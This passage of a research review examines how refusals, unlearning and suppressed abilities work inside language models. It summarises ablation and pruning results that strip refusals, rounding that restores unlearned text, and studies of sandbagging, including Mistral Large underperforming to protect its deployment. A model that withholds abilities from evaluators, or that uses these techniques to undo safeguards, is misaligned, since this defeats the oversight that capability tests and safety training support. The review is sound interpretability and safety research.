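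The figure of 3 in 520 may undercount harmful answers. Liu, Li and Wu find the 96 unclear answers more concerning than the warnings, because some of the unclear ones begin the requested article or story before changing course. If all 96 were also harmful, the rate would be 19%.

The warnings also show a weakness of the refusal margin, which compares only refusal tokens with compliance tokens. An answer that opens with "Hacking into someone's computer" begins with neither, and such an opening can win even if refusal tokens still outscore compliance tokens. This could explain why most answers changed form although more than a third of the margin was left. In this model, then, disrupting the refusal margin doesn't necessarily produce harmful answers. The model still gave warnings even after Liu, Li and Wu ablated 500 neurons.

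Some of the 50 neurons may work against clear refusals on certain topics. On 17 requests about suicide, ablating them turned seven unclear answers into refusals. Liu, Li and Wu suggest that some of these neurons soften the model's wording.

### Eight behaviors

Liu, Li and Wu applied the same method to eight behaviors of Qwen3-4B, finding and ablating 50 high-scoring neurons for each. The margin fell by 64% for refusal and by 80% for resisting sycophancy, which here means correcting a user's false claim instead of agreeing with it. Ablation had no effect on the margin for the other six behaviors: choosing between English and Chinese, recalling facts, starting step-by-step reasoning, recognizing math, calling tools and writing code.

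They attribute the pattern to post-training. A pretrained model tends to go along with requests and claims, so post-training has to oppose this habit to produce refusal and correction. The other six behaviors build on habits the model already had.

This is suggestive, but it rests on comparing two behaviors with six in one model, and the classification isn't always clear. The results table lists tool use as a behavior that post-training didn't oppose, but according to the text, post-training did oppose it and attention carried the behavior. Code is also ambiguous. Ablating the code neurons had no effect in Qwen3-4B but made SmolLM3-3B write more code. The neurons in SmolLM3-3B had apparently been suppressing a pretrained habit, which is closer to a real cancellation than anything in the refusal results.

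The sycophancy tests also illustrate how small margins make answers easy to change. Ablating one neuron in the smaller Qwen3.5-2B stopped it from correcting 1 of 16 false claims, and ablating another stopped it from correcting 2. Ablating both stopped it from correcting 5. The two neurons' effects on the margin may still be additive, since an answer changes only when its margin crosses zero.

### The FFN/Skip ratio

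To predict where ablation will work, Liu, Li and Wu compare the last MLP's contribution to a behavior with what the stream already contains when it enters the last layer:

FFN/Skip = |d·m| / |d·h|

Here d is the direction that separates the two sets of tokens, m is the output of the last MLP (feed-forward network), and h is the stream entering the last layer. Across 13 models from four families, this ratio explained 81% of the variation in how much ablation lowered the refusal margin.

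The FFN/Skip ratio doesn't measure opposition because it discards the signs of the contributions. Suppose the stream contributes −4 to the refusal margin and the last MLP contributes +6. FFN/Skip is 1.5, the margin is 2 and the cancellation ratio is 5. If the stream contributes +4 instead, FFN/Skip is still 1.5, but the margin is 10 and the cancellation ratio is 1. A high FFN/Skip ratio therefore shows that much of the decision forms late, but not that the last layer overturns an earlier decision. With signs, the same data would have given a cancellation ratio for this two-way split.

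The ratio's definition is also somewhat unclear. The formula includes only the last MLP, but Liu, Li and Wu later say the ratio also captures signals that attention carries forward from earlier MLPs. They report that an MLP-only version had an R² of just 0.52. They chose the thresholds for "high" and "low" after seeing the results. There are also large exceptions. Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B both lost 39% of their margin, although their ratios were 0.62 and 0.20.

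In Gemma-2-9B, ablation had no effect on the refusal margin, no matter how many neurons were ablated. This model rescales each layer's output before adding it to the stream, and Liu, Li and Wu think that this shields refusal. They also found signs that MLP neurons in earlier layers write a safety signal, which attention then neutralizes before it reaches the output. If so, ablating these neurons does nothing because their contributions are cancelled anyway. But the rescaling also makes the standard coupling inaccurate and leads the method to pick irrelevant early neurons in such models, so it may have ablated the wrong neurons.

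### Heads that suppress refusal

Some reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, contain components that push directly against refusal. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a linear probe to predict from the residual stream whether a model would refuse, and applied it at every token of the reasoning. In well-aligned models, the predicted chance of refusal stayed high until the answer. In several poorly aligned ones, it rose to a similar level during the reasoning but dropped sharply at the last few tokens, the fixed formatting that closes the chain of thought. Yin and colleagues call this drop the "refusal cliff".

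To find its source, they passed each attention head's output at the cliff through the probe separately. Most heads scored near zero, but a few, mainly in deeper layers, scored strongly against refusal. The two main models they tried to repair were distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Before ablation, these models gave harmful answers to almost a third of requests in the JailbreakBench test set. Ablating about 3% of the heads, chosen by their probe scores, brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%.

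In this case, damaging the heads that oppose refusal makes the model safer. Suppose other components contribute +10 toward refusing and these heads contribute −12. The total is −2, so the model complies. Weakening the heads by a quarter changes their contribution to −9, which brings the total to +1, and the model refuses. When a behavior rests on cancellation, a change can therefore make the model more or less safe, depending on which side it weakens.

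However, the probe doesn't establish that the earlier support for refusal was large. Yin and colleagues trained it on refused harmful requests and ordinary conversations, so it may partly detect that a request is harmful rather than that the model is about to refuse. Cao and colleagues found that these two signals can diverge in fine-tuned models. The high score during reasoning could mean that the model recognizes the harm but has not yet prepared a refusal.

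Yin and colleagues also caution that later components may compensate for the ablated heads, that a head can serve several purposes, and that ablating many heads can make a model's output collapse, which would also lower the rate of harmful answers. Their fine-tuning results provide separate evidence that the ability to refuse was still there. Training on 700 examples, chosen because the drop was largest on them, lowered harmful answers on JailbreakBench from 31–32% to 3–5%, almost as far as training on the full set of about 40,000.

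Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, found a similar contest between heads in two chat models with about 7 billion parameters. On prompts that encourage a model to keep writing, switching off some heads increased harmful answers and switching off others reduced them. They call the first group "safety heads" and the second "continuation heads", because they believe the second group carries the pretrained tendency to continue a text.

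With these prompts, 16% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers to AdvBench requests were harmful. Amplifying three safety heads lowered this to 4%, while amplifying three continuation heads raised it to 64%. These changes don't show which set of heads is stronger, since a rate of 16% has much more room to rise than to fall, but they do show that parts of one network push the same decision in opposite directions. The continuation heads are also the most direct evidence for the kind of opposing part that Liu, Li and Wu describe.

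### Answer letters and refusal

Some components make a refusal less likely without writing against it. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, studied a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B often refused these questions when they were open-ended but almost never when it had to choose a letter from A to D.

They ranked attention heads by how much each one raised the logits of the four answer letters, then ablated the top ten on questions that the model usually refused when they were open-ended. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of a token that begins refusals rose from about 0.007 to 0.05. Ablating random heads from the same layers changed little. The effect was weaker in Qwen3-8B.

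The rise could be the end of a cancellation, in which these heads had been lowering the refusal token's logit. It could also be softmax competition, in which the heads only raised the letters and the refusal token gained probability when they stopped. If only the correct letter's logit had changed, every other token's probability would have grown by the same factor:

(1 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.77) ≈ 1.5

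The refusal token would then have reached only about 0.011, not 0.05. But the heads were chosen because they raise all four letters. Suppose the letters had a combined probability of 0.98 before the ablation and 0.86 after it. The probability of every other token would then have grown sevenfold, taking the refusal token from 0.007 to about 0.05 without any change in its own logit. Competition could therefore explain the whole result. Measuring the logits of the refusal token and the letters separately, before and after ablation, would show whether it does.

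The multiple-choice format seems more likely to prevent a refusal from building up than to cancel one that has already formed. Epifantsev and colleagues used the tuned lens, a trained version of the logit lens, to estimate each token's probability after every layer. The refusal token became gradually more likely from about layer 11 in open-ended questions, but its probability stayed near zero throughout in multiple-choice questions. At layer 11, the residual stream was also much less aligned with the refusal direction in multiple-choice questions (a cosine of about 0.035) than in the open-ended versions (0.11 to 0.12).

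Even if the heads only promote the letters, they still oppose refusal by lowering the refusal token's margin over the correct letter. Ablating them raised this margin by about 2 nats, but it remained far below zero.

### Adding up the two sides

Two studies from 2026 measure how all the attention layers and MLPs contribute to refusal, instead of picking out a few neurons or heads. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) examined which earlier components supply the refusal direction at one chosen layer in each of four models. Removing the direction from the outputs of 28% to 48% of these components had 88% to 101% of the effect of removing it from the whole residual stream. Attention supplied most of the difference between harmful and harmless requests. The MLPs' contributions were more spread out, and some pointed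 against the refusal direction.

Siu and colleagues kept the components from which the refusal direction most needed to be removed to stop the model refusing. Removing it from a component that opposes refusal would strengthen refusal, so their procedure tends to leave such components out. An MLP could make a large contribution against refusal and still be missing from the final set.

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, come closest to reporting total pushes for and against refusal. They studied 18 pairs of base and chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They read the refusal margin from the residual stream before and after each attention layer and MLP, and called the change that part's "refusal writing". They then subtracted each part's average refusal writing on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones.

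By this measure, late MLPs write most of the refusal. The last quarter of the layers typically accounted for 64% of the MLPs' positive writing in the chat models, compared with 23% in the base models. This is compatible with the larger role that Siu and colleagues found for attention, because they looked at earlier layers, where the model is still computing whether a request is harmful.

Weng and colleagues also report C, the total negative writing divided by the total positive writing, for each type of layer. Since C = N/P, the cancellation ratio follows directly:

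(P + N) / |P − N| = (1 + C) / |1 − C|

The last column for each stage is calculated from their figures:

| Type of layer | C in base models | Cancellation ratio | C in chat models | Cancellation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLPs | 0.78 | 8.1 | 0.32 | 1.9 |
| Attention | 1.66 | 4.0 | 1.20 | 11 |

Weng and colleagues interpret both declines in C as less cancellation. This is right for the MLPs, whose positive contributions came to clearly outweigh the negative ones. But attention's C fell from well above 1 to just above 1, so its positive and negative contributions became more evenly matched and its cancellation ratio rose. A ratio of 11 describes a small net contribution from attention, and most of the refusal margin comes from the MLPs, so the high ratio doesn't necessarily make refusal precarious.

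Combining the MLPs and attention gives a rough estimate for a whole model. In Qwen3-8B, the MLPs wrote a net +16.7 and attention a net −1.9. If this model had the values of C reported for chat models overall, the totals would be about 34 for refusal and 20 against, with a cancellation ratio of 3.6. The chance level for 72 terms, one for each attention layer and MLP in this model, is about 8.5. At this level of detail, the contributions would therefore cancel less than expected by chance, although the chance level would also be lower if the terms were unequal in size.

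This estimate is uncertain, partly because it depends on which tokens count as refusals. With another set of tokens, attention's net writing in Qwen3-8B changed from −1.9 to +7.7, while the MLPs' fell to 7.2. Each reading also rescales the stream, so a layer that writes something unrelated to refusal can lower the margin by making the stream larger. Some of the negative writing may therefore not be opposition. However, counting heads and neurons separately could only raise the ratio.

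The two sides also respond to each other. Weng and colleagues swapped early attention outputs between harmful and harmless requests, then held either the MLPs or attention fixed in selected later layers. Holding the MLPs fixed removed 26% to 83% of the swap's effect on the refusal margin in three models, so these MLPs had been passing the change on. Holding attention fixed made the effect 15% larger in Llama-3.1-8B and 35% larger in Qwen3-8B, so later attention had been partly offsetting the change in those models, as in self-repair. In Gemma-4-12B, later attention had instead been adding to the effect.

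Subtracting the average for harmless requests removes any opposing contribution that is the same on both kinds of request, and that contribution may be large. Suppose some components add 30 to the refusal margin on harmful requests and 5 on harmless ones, while others subtract 20 on both. The margin is +10 on harmful requests and −15 on harmless ones. Measured from zero, the cancellation ratio on harmful requests is 50/10, or 5. After the subtraction, the supporting components contribute +25 and the opposing ones contribute nothing, so the ratio is 1. A general tendency to comply with every request, which is the opponent Liu, Li and Wu have in mind, would also disappear from Weng and colleagues' totals. To measure it, researchers would have to add up the contributions to the refusal margin on harmful requests alone, without subtracting the harmless average.

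## Suppressed words, knowledge and abilities

Besides suppressing harmful answers, developers and users forbid certain words, train models to forget certain texts and, in experiments, make models hide what they can do. Any of these cases involves cancellation only if a new contribution opposes the unwanted output. The output might instead disappear because the contribution that produced it has become weaker.

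### A forbidden word

*Semantic Gravity Wells* uses 2,500 prompts that each have one natural single-word answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered every prompt 16 times under an instruction not to use that word, for a total of 40,000 samples. The instruction often failed when the word had been likely to begin with. If the word's probability without the instruction (P₀) was below 0.2, it appeared in 5% of samples. If P₀ was 0.8 or more, it appeared in 44%. The average rate roughly follows the curve

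violation rate = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P₀)

although individual prompts vary widely around it.

The 903 prompts with the highest P₀ are the best place to look for cancellation. On 465 of them the model's most likely answer avoided the word, and on the other 438 it used the word. The paper measured what the last layer directly added to the word's logit in each group. The two right-hand columns are calculated from its figures:

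| Outcome | MLP | Attention | Sum | Cancellation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word avoided | +9.66 | −1.18 | +8.48 | 1.3 |
| Word used | +12.43 | −0.78 | +11.65 | 1.1 |

Attention lowers the word's logit, but by much less than the MLP raises it. The summed contributions differ by 3.17 logits between cases where the model follows the instruction and cases where it doesn't. When the model follows it, the MLP raises the logit by 2.77 less, which is 87% of the difference, and attention lowers it by 0.40 more. Without the instruction, the two groups had nearly identical contributions, so the difference isn't due to some words being harder to suppress.

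The weaker MLP push could still come from a cancellation elsewhere. Attention carries the instruction from earlier tokens to the current one, which changes the last MLP's input. If that signal offsets whatever normally activates the neurons that promote "Paris", the cancellation happens at those neurons' input, as Lee and colleagues found for GPT-2's toxic neurons after preference training. This is a guess, because the paper that reports the weaker push doesn't examine single neurons. Its measurements also cover only one logit in one layer, and the difference between the logits of the forbidden word and the model's replacement for it would be more informative.

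The paper tested where the instruction takes effect by copying the residual stream at the answer position from a run without the instruction into a run with it, after one layer at a time. When the model had avoided the word, copying after layer 25 or any earlier layer raised the word's probability by at most 0.07 on average, even though the copied stream held no trace of the instruction. The last two layers can therefore apply most of the suppression by themselves, by reading the instruction from earlier tokens. Copying after layer 26 raised the probability by 0.24.

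In this one model, opposition explains only part of how the instruction works. In 40% of failures, the instruction lowered the forbidden word's probability by more than 0.1, but not by enough. In another 33% it changed the probability little, and in 27% it raised it, perhaps because mentioning a word also makes the model more likely to produce it. The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, so this attention pattern doesn't appear to explain the failures.

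### Forgotten text that returns after rounding

Machine unlearning is further training meant to make a model forget particular texts, such as copyrighted books or private data, without retraining it from scratch. Common methods lower the probability of those texts, and some add a second loss term to preserve the model's other knowledge. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that rounding the weights to four bits restores much of the forgotten text. With methods that include the second loss term, models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision and 83% after rounding.

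One of their cases is a 7-billion-parameter model that had to forget the Harry Potter novels but keep its knowledge of a fan wiki about them. The scores measure overlap with the correct text, from 0 to 100:

| Model | Copying from the novels | Knowledge of the wiki |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 66.9 |
| Original, four bits | 85.3 | 50.5 |
| Unlearned | 13.0 | 33.7 |
| Unlearned, eight bits | 12.4 | 35.1 |
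| Unlearned, four bits | 75.6 | 51.3 |

Rounding to four bits normally makes a model worse, as it did for the original. But rounding the unlearned model also repaired the wiki knowledge that unlearning had damaged, and left both its scores close to those of the rounded original. Rounding seems to have undone the unlearning along with its side effects.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by the size of the weight changes. Rounding to N bits replaces a weight w with

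Δ × round(w / Δ), where Δ = (largest absolute weight) / 2^(N−1)

If the largest weight in a group is 200, four-bit quantization rounds each weight to a multiple of the step Δ = 25, so every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes zero. The eight-bit step is about 1.6. Developers use small learning rates for unlearning to avoid harming the model, so most weights change too little to round to a different value. In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) measured a mean change of 0.00003 in such a model, against a four-bit step of 0.268. More than 99.9% of its weights rounded to the same value as before unlearning.

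Rounding undoes unlearning by erasing the update, which is different from upsetting a balance between opposing contributions. Suppose the original network contributes +12 toward a memorized sentence and unlearning adds −14, leaving −2. Shrinking the −14 by 15% would be enough to bring the sentence back, but rounding deletes nearly all of it, returning the total to almost +12. The sentence would also return if unlearning had only weakened the original contribution, because rounding restores the old weights however the update changed them. The recovery is therefore evidence that the update was easy to erase, not that large terms were cancelling.

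### Which updates disappear

Small changes to many weights normally survive rounding, even when each is smaller than half a step, as Yuan and Yuan (2026) point out in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*. Suppose the step is 1 and every weight rises by 0.01. If the weights are scattered evenly between rounding thresholds, about 1% of them cross a threshold and jump by a full step, so the average change is still 0.01. We should therefore expect the vast majority of weights to round to their old values even when the update as a whole survives, so Mishra and Mehreen's 99.9% figure doesn't show that the update was lost.

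Yuan and Yuan estimate how far an update's effect stands out from the noise that rounding adds:

signal-to-noise ratio ≈ √(d × |Δw| / Δ)

where d is the number of weights that changed and |Δw| is the typical size of the change. For a model with 7 billion weights and the changes that Mishra and Mehreen measured, the ratio would be in the hundreds. The estimate assumes that the weights are evenly scattered and contribute about equally. It fails if the changed weights all sit inside one rounding interval.

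According to Yuan and Yuan, this happened in the earlier experiments because of the number format used during training. The training code stored weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which larger numbers are spaced further apart. Near 0.01, neighboring values are about 0.00006 apart. A training step of 0.00001 is less than half that gap, so the stored weight never changes, however many such steps follow. Near 0.001, the gap is only 0.000008, so the same step does change the weight. In the code that Zhang and colleagues used, 82.9% of the weights never changed, and nearly all the changes were in weights smaller than about 0.004. (Mishra and Mehreen had likewise found 82.98% of weights identical, but attributed the recovery to small updates.) Some four-bit formats have a wide interval around zero and erase the changes almost completely.

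Yuan and Yuan tested this by changing only how training stored the weights. Stochastic rounding moves a weight that falls between two representable values to one of them at random, with odds that make the result correct on average. After ten passes through the data, the models' copying score in one four-bit format was 30.2 with ordinary storage and 0.09 with stochastic rounding. Those models had forgotten far too much, so they also stopped training earlier. In the resulting models, four-bit rounding raised the score from 9.1 to 34.0 with ordinary storage, but only from 10.8 to 12.8 with stochastic rounding.

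Stochastic rounding also made the overall weight change 79% larger, which could account for some of the improvement. A separate experiment on a 1-billion-parameter model avoided bfloat16 and restricted unlearning to 9% of the weights. Four-bit rounding raised the score for forgotten answers by 26 points when these were the weights nearest zero, but didn't raise it at all when they were selected at random. So the location of an update can be enough to make rounding erase it, though the size of the update also mattered in the 7-billion-parameter model.

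Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, give a rival explanation that is closer to a precarious balance. When they moved an unlearned model's weights in random directions, forgetting deteriorated much faster than other knowledge. In their view, unlearning leaves the model in a narrow region of weight space, and rounding the weights pushes it out. High cancellation could make that region narrow, but so could other kinds of sensitivity, and Wang and colleagues didn't measure opposing contributions.

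If narrowness alone explained the recovery, four-bit rounding should also have disrupted the models trained with stochastic rounding. It mostly didn't, although the different training may have left those models in a wider region. Adding random noise as large as the rounding error would be a direct test. Noise doesn't restore old weights, so if deletion is the main cause, noise should bring back much less of the text than rounding does.

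### Methods meant to survive rounding

One approach is to change fewer weights by larger amounts. Zhang and colleagues' method, SURE, trains only the parts of the network with the largest gradients for forgetting, at a higher learning rate. For one unlearning method, this lowered the score for copying the novels after four-bit rounding from 70.9 to 16.1, but the score for wiki knowledge also fell, from 50.4 to 34.9. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) concentrates the update in the small matrices that LoRA adds. For one unlearning method, this raised the four-bit model's score on the material it should retain from 50.2 to 58.1.

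Wang, Deng and colleagues imitate rounding during training by rounding the most sensitive weights when they compute the forgetting loss. They update only the layers that matter most for forgetting. Their main test measured how much a model copies news articles after four-bit rounding. A model retrained without the articles scores 18.5. For one unlearning method, their procedure cut the score from 33.8 to 22.2. SURE reached 19.3 but preserved less of the model's other knowledge (32.5, compared with 38.9 for their procedure).

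Mishra and Mehreen instead penalize the unlearned model if its logits stay within 0.5 of the original's. They argue that larger changes in logits require larger changes in weights, but billions of tiny weight changes can shift a logit just as far. The penalty had almost no benefit in their tests. Copying after four-bit rounding was 24.4 without the penalty and 24.2 in their best setting with it, but above 24.4 in most settings.

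The effect of rounding depends on the unlearning method. The benchmark study *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that four-bit rounding raised knowledge of the forgotten material from 2.1 to 30.3 for one method. For another, it lowered knowledge the model was supposed to keep, which looks like ordinary damage from rounding.

Unlike these methods, *Erase or Hide* (2025) examines whether unlearning works by opposition, and it offers the closest thing to direct evidence of a cancelling term. Using attribution scores, it finds that common methods create "spurious unlearning neurons", which have a negative influence on the forgotten knowledge and leave its source in place. Its remedy, SSIUU, penalizes the growth of negative influence during unlearning. It reports that models trained this way kept the knowledge suppressed under later retraining, even on harmless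 data, better than models trained with existing methods. If so, limiting the opposing term makes forgetting more durable, as expected if unlearning works by cancellation. However, attribution scores can be wrong for parts that react to one another, so ablating those neurons together and measuring the effect would strengthen the case.

### A feature behind a threshold

In a network with thresholds, a suppressed signal can be present and still contribute exactly nothing to the output. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, built a network small enough to follow this in full. It compresses 16 input features into 4 numbers and then reconstructs them:

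h = Ex, output = ReLU(Uh + b)

Here x is the input, E the encoder, U the decoder and b a list of biases, one per output. Sixteen features have to share four dimensions, so some of them overlap. In the main experiment, features A and B point in exactly opposite directions, so deleting B's direction would delete A too.

Samanta and colleagues trained the network to stop reporting B while the encoder stayed fixed. When only B is present, with strength m, its output before the ReLU is

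z = qm + b_B

where q is how strongly B drives its own output and b_B is that output's bias. In all 100 networks with this geometry, q was still positive after the training. The bias had become negative enough to keep z below zero, where the ReLU turns it into silence. For example, a signal of +3 and a bias of −4 give an output of zero. With the old bias of, say, −0.5, the output would be 2.5.

To check this, they restored only B's bias to its earlier value and measured how well the output distinguished inputs with B from inputs without it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the score rose from 0.505 to 0.815. The recovery was partial. With a threshold that allowed about 1% false alarms, the output detected 35.5% of the inputs with B. As a control, they replaced the ReLU with an absolute value, which also made the silent output active. This gave a score of 0.159 because the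 output responded more strongly to A than to B. Making a silent output active therefore does not necessarily recover a suppressed ability.

Here a signal and a constant cancel before the output, as in GPT-2's toxic neurons. But the cancellation depended on the encoder being fixed. In a network with an extra trainable layer, restoring the bias raised the score only from 0.509 to 0.538. When the encoder could learn as fast as the decoder, the score after restoring the bias was 0.501, because B's signal had almost vanished from the four shared numbers.

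B's signal shrank even when nothing trained the network to suppress it. After the fixed-encoder stage, Samanta and colleagues trained only the other 15 outputs, and the strength of B in the encoder fell from about 0.2 to 0.0025. B varies independently of the other features, so it only interferes with their outputs, and training removes it. When the researchers set B to zero in the training inputs, its strength stayed at 0.2. A more flexible classifier could still detect the weakened signal, with a score of 0.72.

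Suppression can thus begin as a cancellation and turn into a real weakening as training continues. Samanta and colleagues don't claim that unlearning in language models follows the same course. One difference is the activation function. When they replaced the ReLU with GELU, a smooth function common in language models, suppression made B's output about twenty times smaller but didn't hide it behind a threshold, and left its score at 0.851.

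### Withheld abilities and random noise

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. It matters for safety because developers and governments use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, proposed a simple way to detect it, which is to damage the model slightly and see whether it improves:

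1. Add Gaussian noise to the model's weights and run the test.
2. Raise the standard deviation of the noise from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, testing the model each time.
3. Repeat the sweep with five random seeds and divide the best score by the score without noise.

A model that is doing its best should gain little from random damage, so this improvement ratio should stay near 1. Tice and colleagues compared normal models with three kinds of underperforming ones. Some had instructions to answer incorrectly. Others were "password-locked", meaning that developers had trained them to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. The last, Mistral Large, had instructions to do its best but came across a developer's note saying that a model that did too well wouldn't be deployed. Some of the results:

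| Model and test | Reason for underperforming | Ratio, normal | Ratio, underperforming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, hazardous knowledge | Instruction | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Phi-3-medium, school science | Instruction | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Mistral-7B, hazardous knowledge | Password lock | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| DeepSeek-7B, school math | Password lock | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large, school math | Developer's note | 1.08 | 1.52 |

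Ratios for normal models never exceeded 1.15. A single sweep usually produced a higher ratio than any from the corresponding normal model, with success rates from 61% for Llama-3-8B to 100% for a fine-tuned Mistral-7B. Mistral Large originally solved 66.6% of a set of 30 math problems, and two noisy versions of it solved all 30.

Cancellation would explain these results if the model's knowledge still contributed toward the right answer and something else contributed slightly more against it. If the contributions are +12 and −14, the margin is −2, and independent errors of 10% in each would make it positive on about 14% of questions. But errors that vary independently between questions can't produce a perfect score, since even very large ones would leave about half of the margins negative. Full recovery requires a change that weakens the suppression on nearly every question. The model answers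 all the questions with the same noisy weights, so a lucky draw could do this. The best scores did keep rising as Tice and colleagues tried more draws, up to 100.

Other explanations don't need a large opposing term. Noticing a note and acting on it may be more fragile than doing arithmetic. Mistral Large's written reasoning supports this. Without noise, it included the concern that a correct answer might jeopardize the model's deployment, but the incentive never appeared in the reasoning of the two noised versions with perfect scores. In those runs, noise seems to have removed the reason for a wrong answer before correct and wrong answers could compete.

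Guessing could account for some of the gains on multiple-choice tests. Phi-3-medium's ratio of 10.29 means its score without noise was below 10%, since no score can exceed 100%. Random guessing among four options would give 25%. A model that recognizes the right answer and avoids it will therefore improve if noise merely makes it guess. Guessing can't explain the recovery on math problems, where the model has to work out the answer.

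*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) proposes that models told to underperform may also favor certain answer positions. A model that mostly picks the third option is ignoring its knowledge of each answer rather than opposing it, and noise that disrupts this habit would let the model use that knowledge. Comparing the contributions toward the right answer with and without the instruction to underperform could distinguish this explanation from cancellation. Those contributions should stay large if something cancels them and shrink if the model no longer works out the answer.

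*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test, with less encouraging results. One team fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.3-70B, some of which hid abilities behind a password, and a second team tried to identify the ones that did. The best-hidden models had learned to imitate a weaker model's actual answers, which made their mistakes look natural. Taylor and colleagues tried noise and some other methods only afterwards, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. Noise sometimes raised the models' scores, but unreliably, and by less than it did in models that had only been told to underperform. It also didn't distinguish sandbagging from harmless underperformance, and they found no strong evidence that it would have let the second team win.

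Training worked much better than noise. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer to a test question restored full performance in every sandbagging model, so the abilities were still intact. Fine-tuning on tests where the model wasn't sandbagging didn't have this effect. Training on a single correct answer sometimes also raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging, so it is more useful for recovering an ability than for proving that a model was withholding one.

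## Does cancellation or concentration explain fragile refusals?

Refusals can fail after rounding, noise or harmless fine-tuning, and cancellation is only one possible reason. There are at least three others:

- Concentration: a few components carry the refusal, so damage to those few is enough to break it.
- Small updates: safety training changes the weights so little that later changes easily undo it.
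- Thin margins: refusal tokens outscore compliance tokens by too little to survive much disturbance, however the difference arises.

All four explanations could be true of the same refusal. It could depend on a few neurons that safety training barely changed, and it could also have strong opposing contributions and a thin margin. The explanations still make different predictions.

### What each explanation predicts

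If a refusal rests on cancellation, damage should affect it as it affects the +12 and −10 in the pruning example, in two ways that concentration does not predict. Weakening the contributions against refusal should strengthen the refusal. Weakening both sides by the same fraction should leave the decision unchanged, even when the same loss of support alone would reverse it.

The size of the effect matters, because nearly every network will contain some opposing contributions. If the contributions were +2.2 and −0.2, removing the negative one would raise the margin by only 10%, from 2.0 to 2.2.

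Cancellation also makes a prediction about random errors. The earlier formula for the relative error of the margin also covers contributions cᵢ of unequal size if n is defined more generally:

s × R / √n, where n = (Σ|cᵢ|)² / Σcᵢ²

Here s is each contribution's independent relative error, R is the cancellation ratio, and n is the effective number of contributions, which equals the actual number when they are all the same size. Concentration means a low n, and cancellation means a high R. At the same margin and n, a refusal with an R of 11 should be eleven times as sensitive to random errors as one with an R of 1. If concentration alone explained fragility, the two would be equally sensitive.

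| Explanation | What should do the most harm | What should make refusal sturdier |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | Damage to the few components that carry refusal | Spreading support over more components |
| Small updates | Rounding, or anything else that restores the old weights | A larger update |
| Thin margins | Any disturbance, on requests the model barely refuses | A larger margin |
| Cancellation | Damage to the support that spares the opposition | Weaker opposition, even with the same support |

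### Thin margins and small updates

Safety training widens the average refusal margin considerably. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) compared base and chat models from three families on harmful prompts. The chat models' margins were higher by an average of 5.0, 11.4 and 11.6 logits, and the margin rose on at least 97.5% of prompts in every family. An increase of 5.0 logits multiplies the odds of a refusal token over a compliance token by about 150.

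Averages can hide borderline cases, however. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) ran one of their fine-tuned models twice on the same hardware with the same settings. The model switched from refusing to complying on 18 of 256 harmless prompts. Tiny numerical differences apparently changed the answer, so the margins on those prompts must have been close to zero.

Models also seem to differ in how much of their internal separation between harmful and harmless requests they can lose before they stop refusing. Cao and colleagues measured this separation in fine-tuned models. Five versions of Gemma kept only 42% to 50% of it just before the answer, yet their compliance rose by at most 8 percentage points. In another model, versions that kept 57% to 76% complied 11 to 20 points more often. Different starting margins could explain this, since a model with a large margin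 can lose half of the separation and still refuse.

The evidence that rounding can erase small updates comes mainly from unlearning, where four-bit rounding can bring back suppressed text. If rounding also erased safety training, a rounded chat model would answer like its base model. After four-bit rounding, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to only about a fifth of requests, about twice its rate before rounding, so an erased update can explain at most part of the loss of refusals.

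### A few percent of the network

The best-known evidence for concentration comes from *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024). Wei and colleagues scored the weights of two Llama-2 chat models for their importance to refusals and to general ability. Removing less than 3% of the 7B model's weights, chosen because they mattered for refusals but not for general ability, made it comply with nearly all harmful requests. Its average accuracy on six ordinary tasks fell from 58% but stayed above 50%. The 3% figure counts individual numbers in the weight matrices, which Wei and colleagues call "neurons", rather than neurons in the usual sense.

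Cancellation could also make refusals fragile. When contributions against refusing nearly cancel those in favor, a small loss of support makes the refusal fail, even if that support comes from many weights. The weight-importance scores can't distinguish cancellation from concentration because they estimate how much deleting a weight would change the model's loss or a layer's output, and ignore the direction of the change.

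Wei and colleagues also removed the weights with the lowest safety scores, which made the 7B model slightly harder to manipulate into harmful answers. They infer that these weights may undermine safety. The result is weak evidence for large contributions opposing refusal, although it resembles the prediction that weakening such contributions strengthens refusal. The scores measure the size of a weight's effect but not its direction, so a strongly opposing weight would have a high score, whereas the lowest-scoring weights each have almost no effect.

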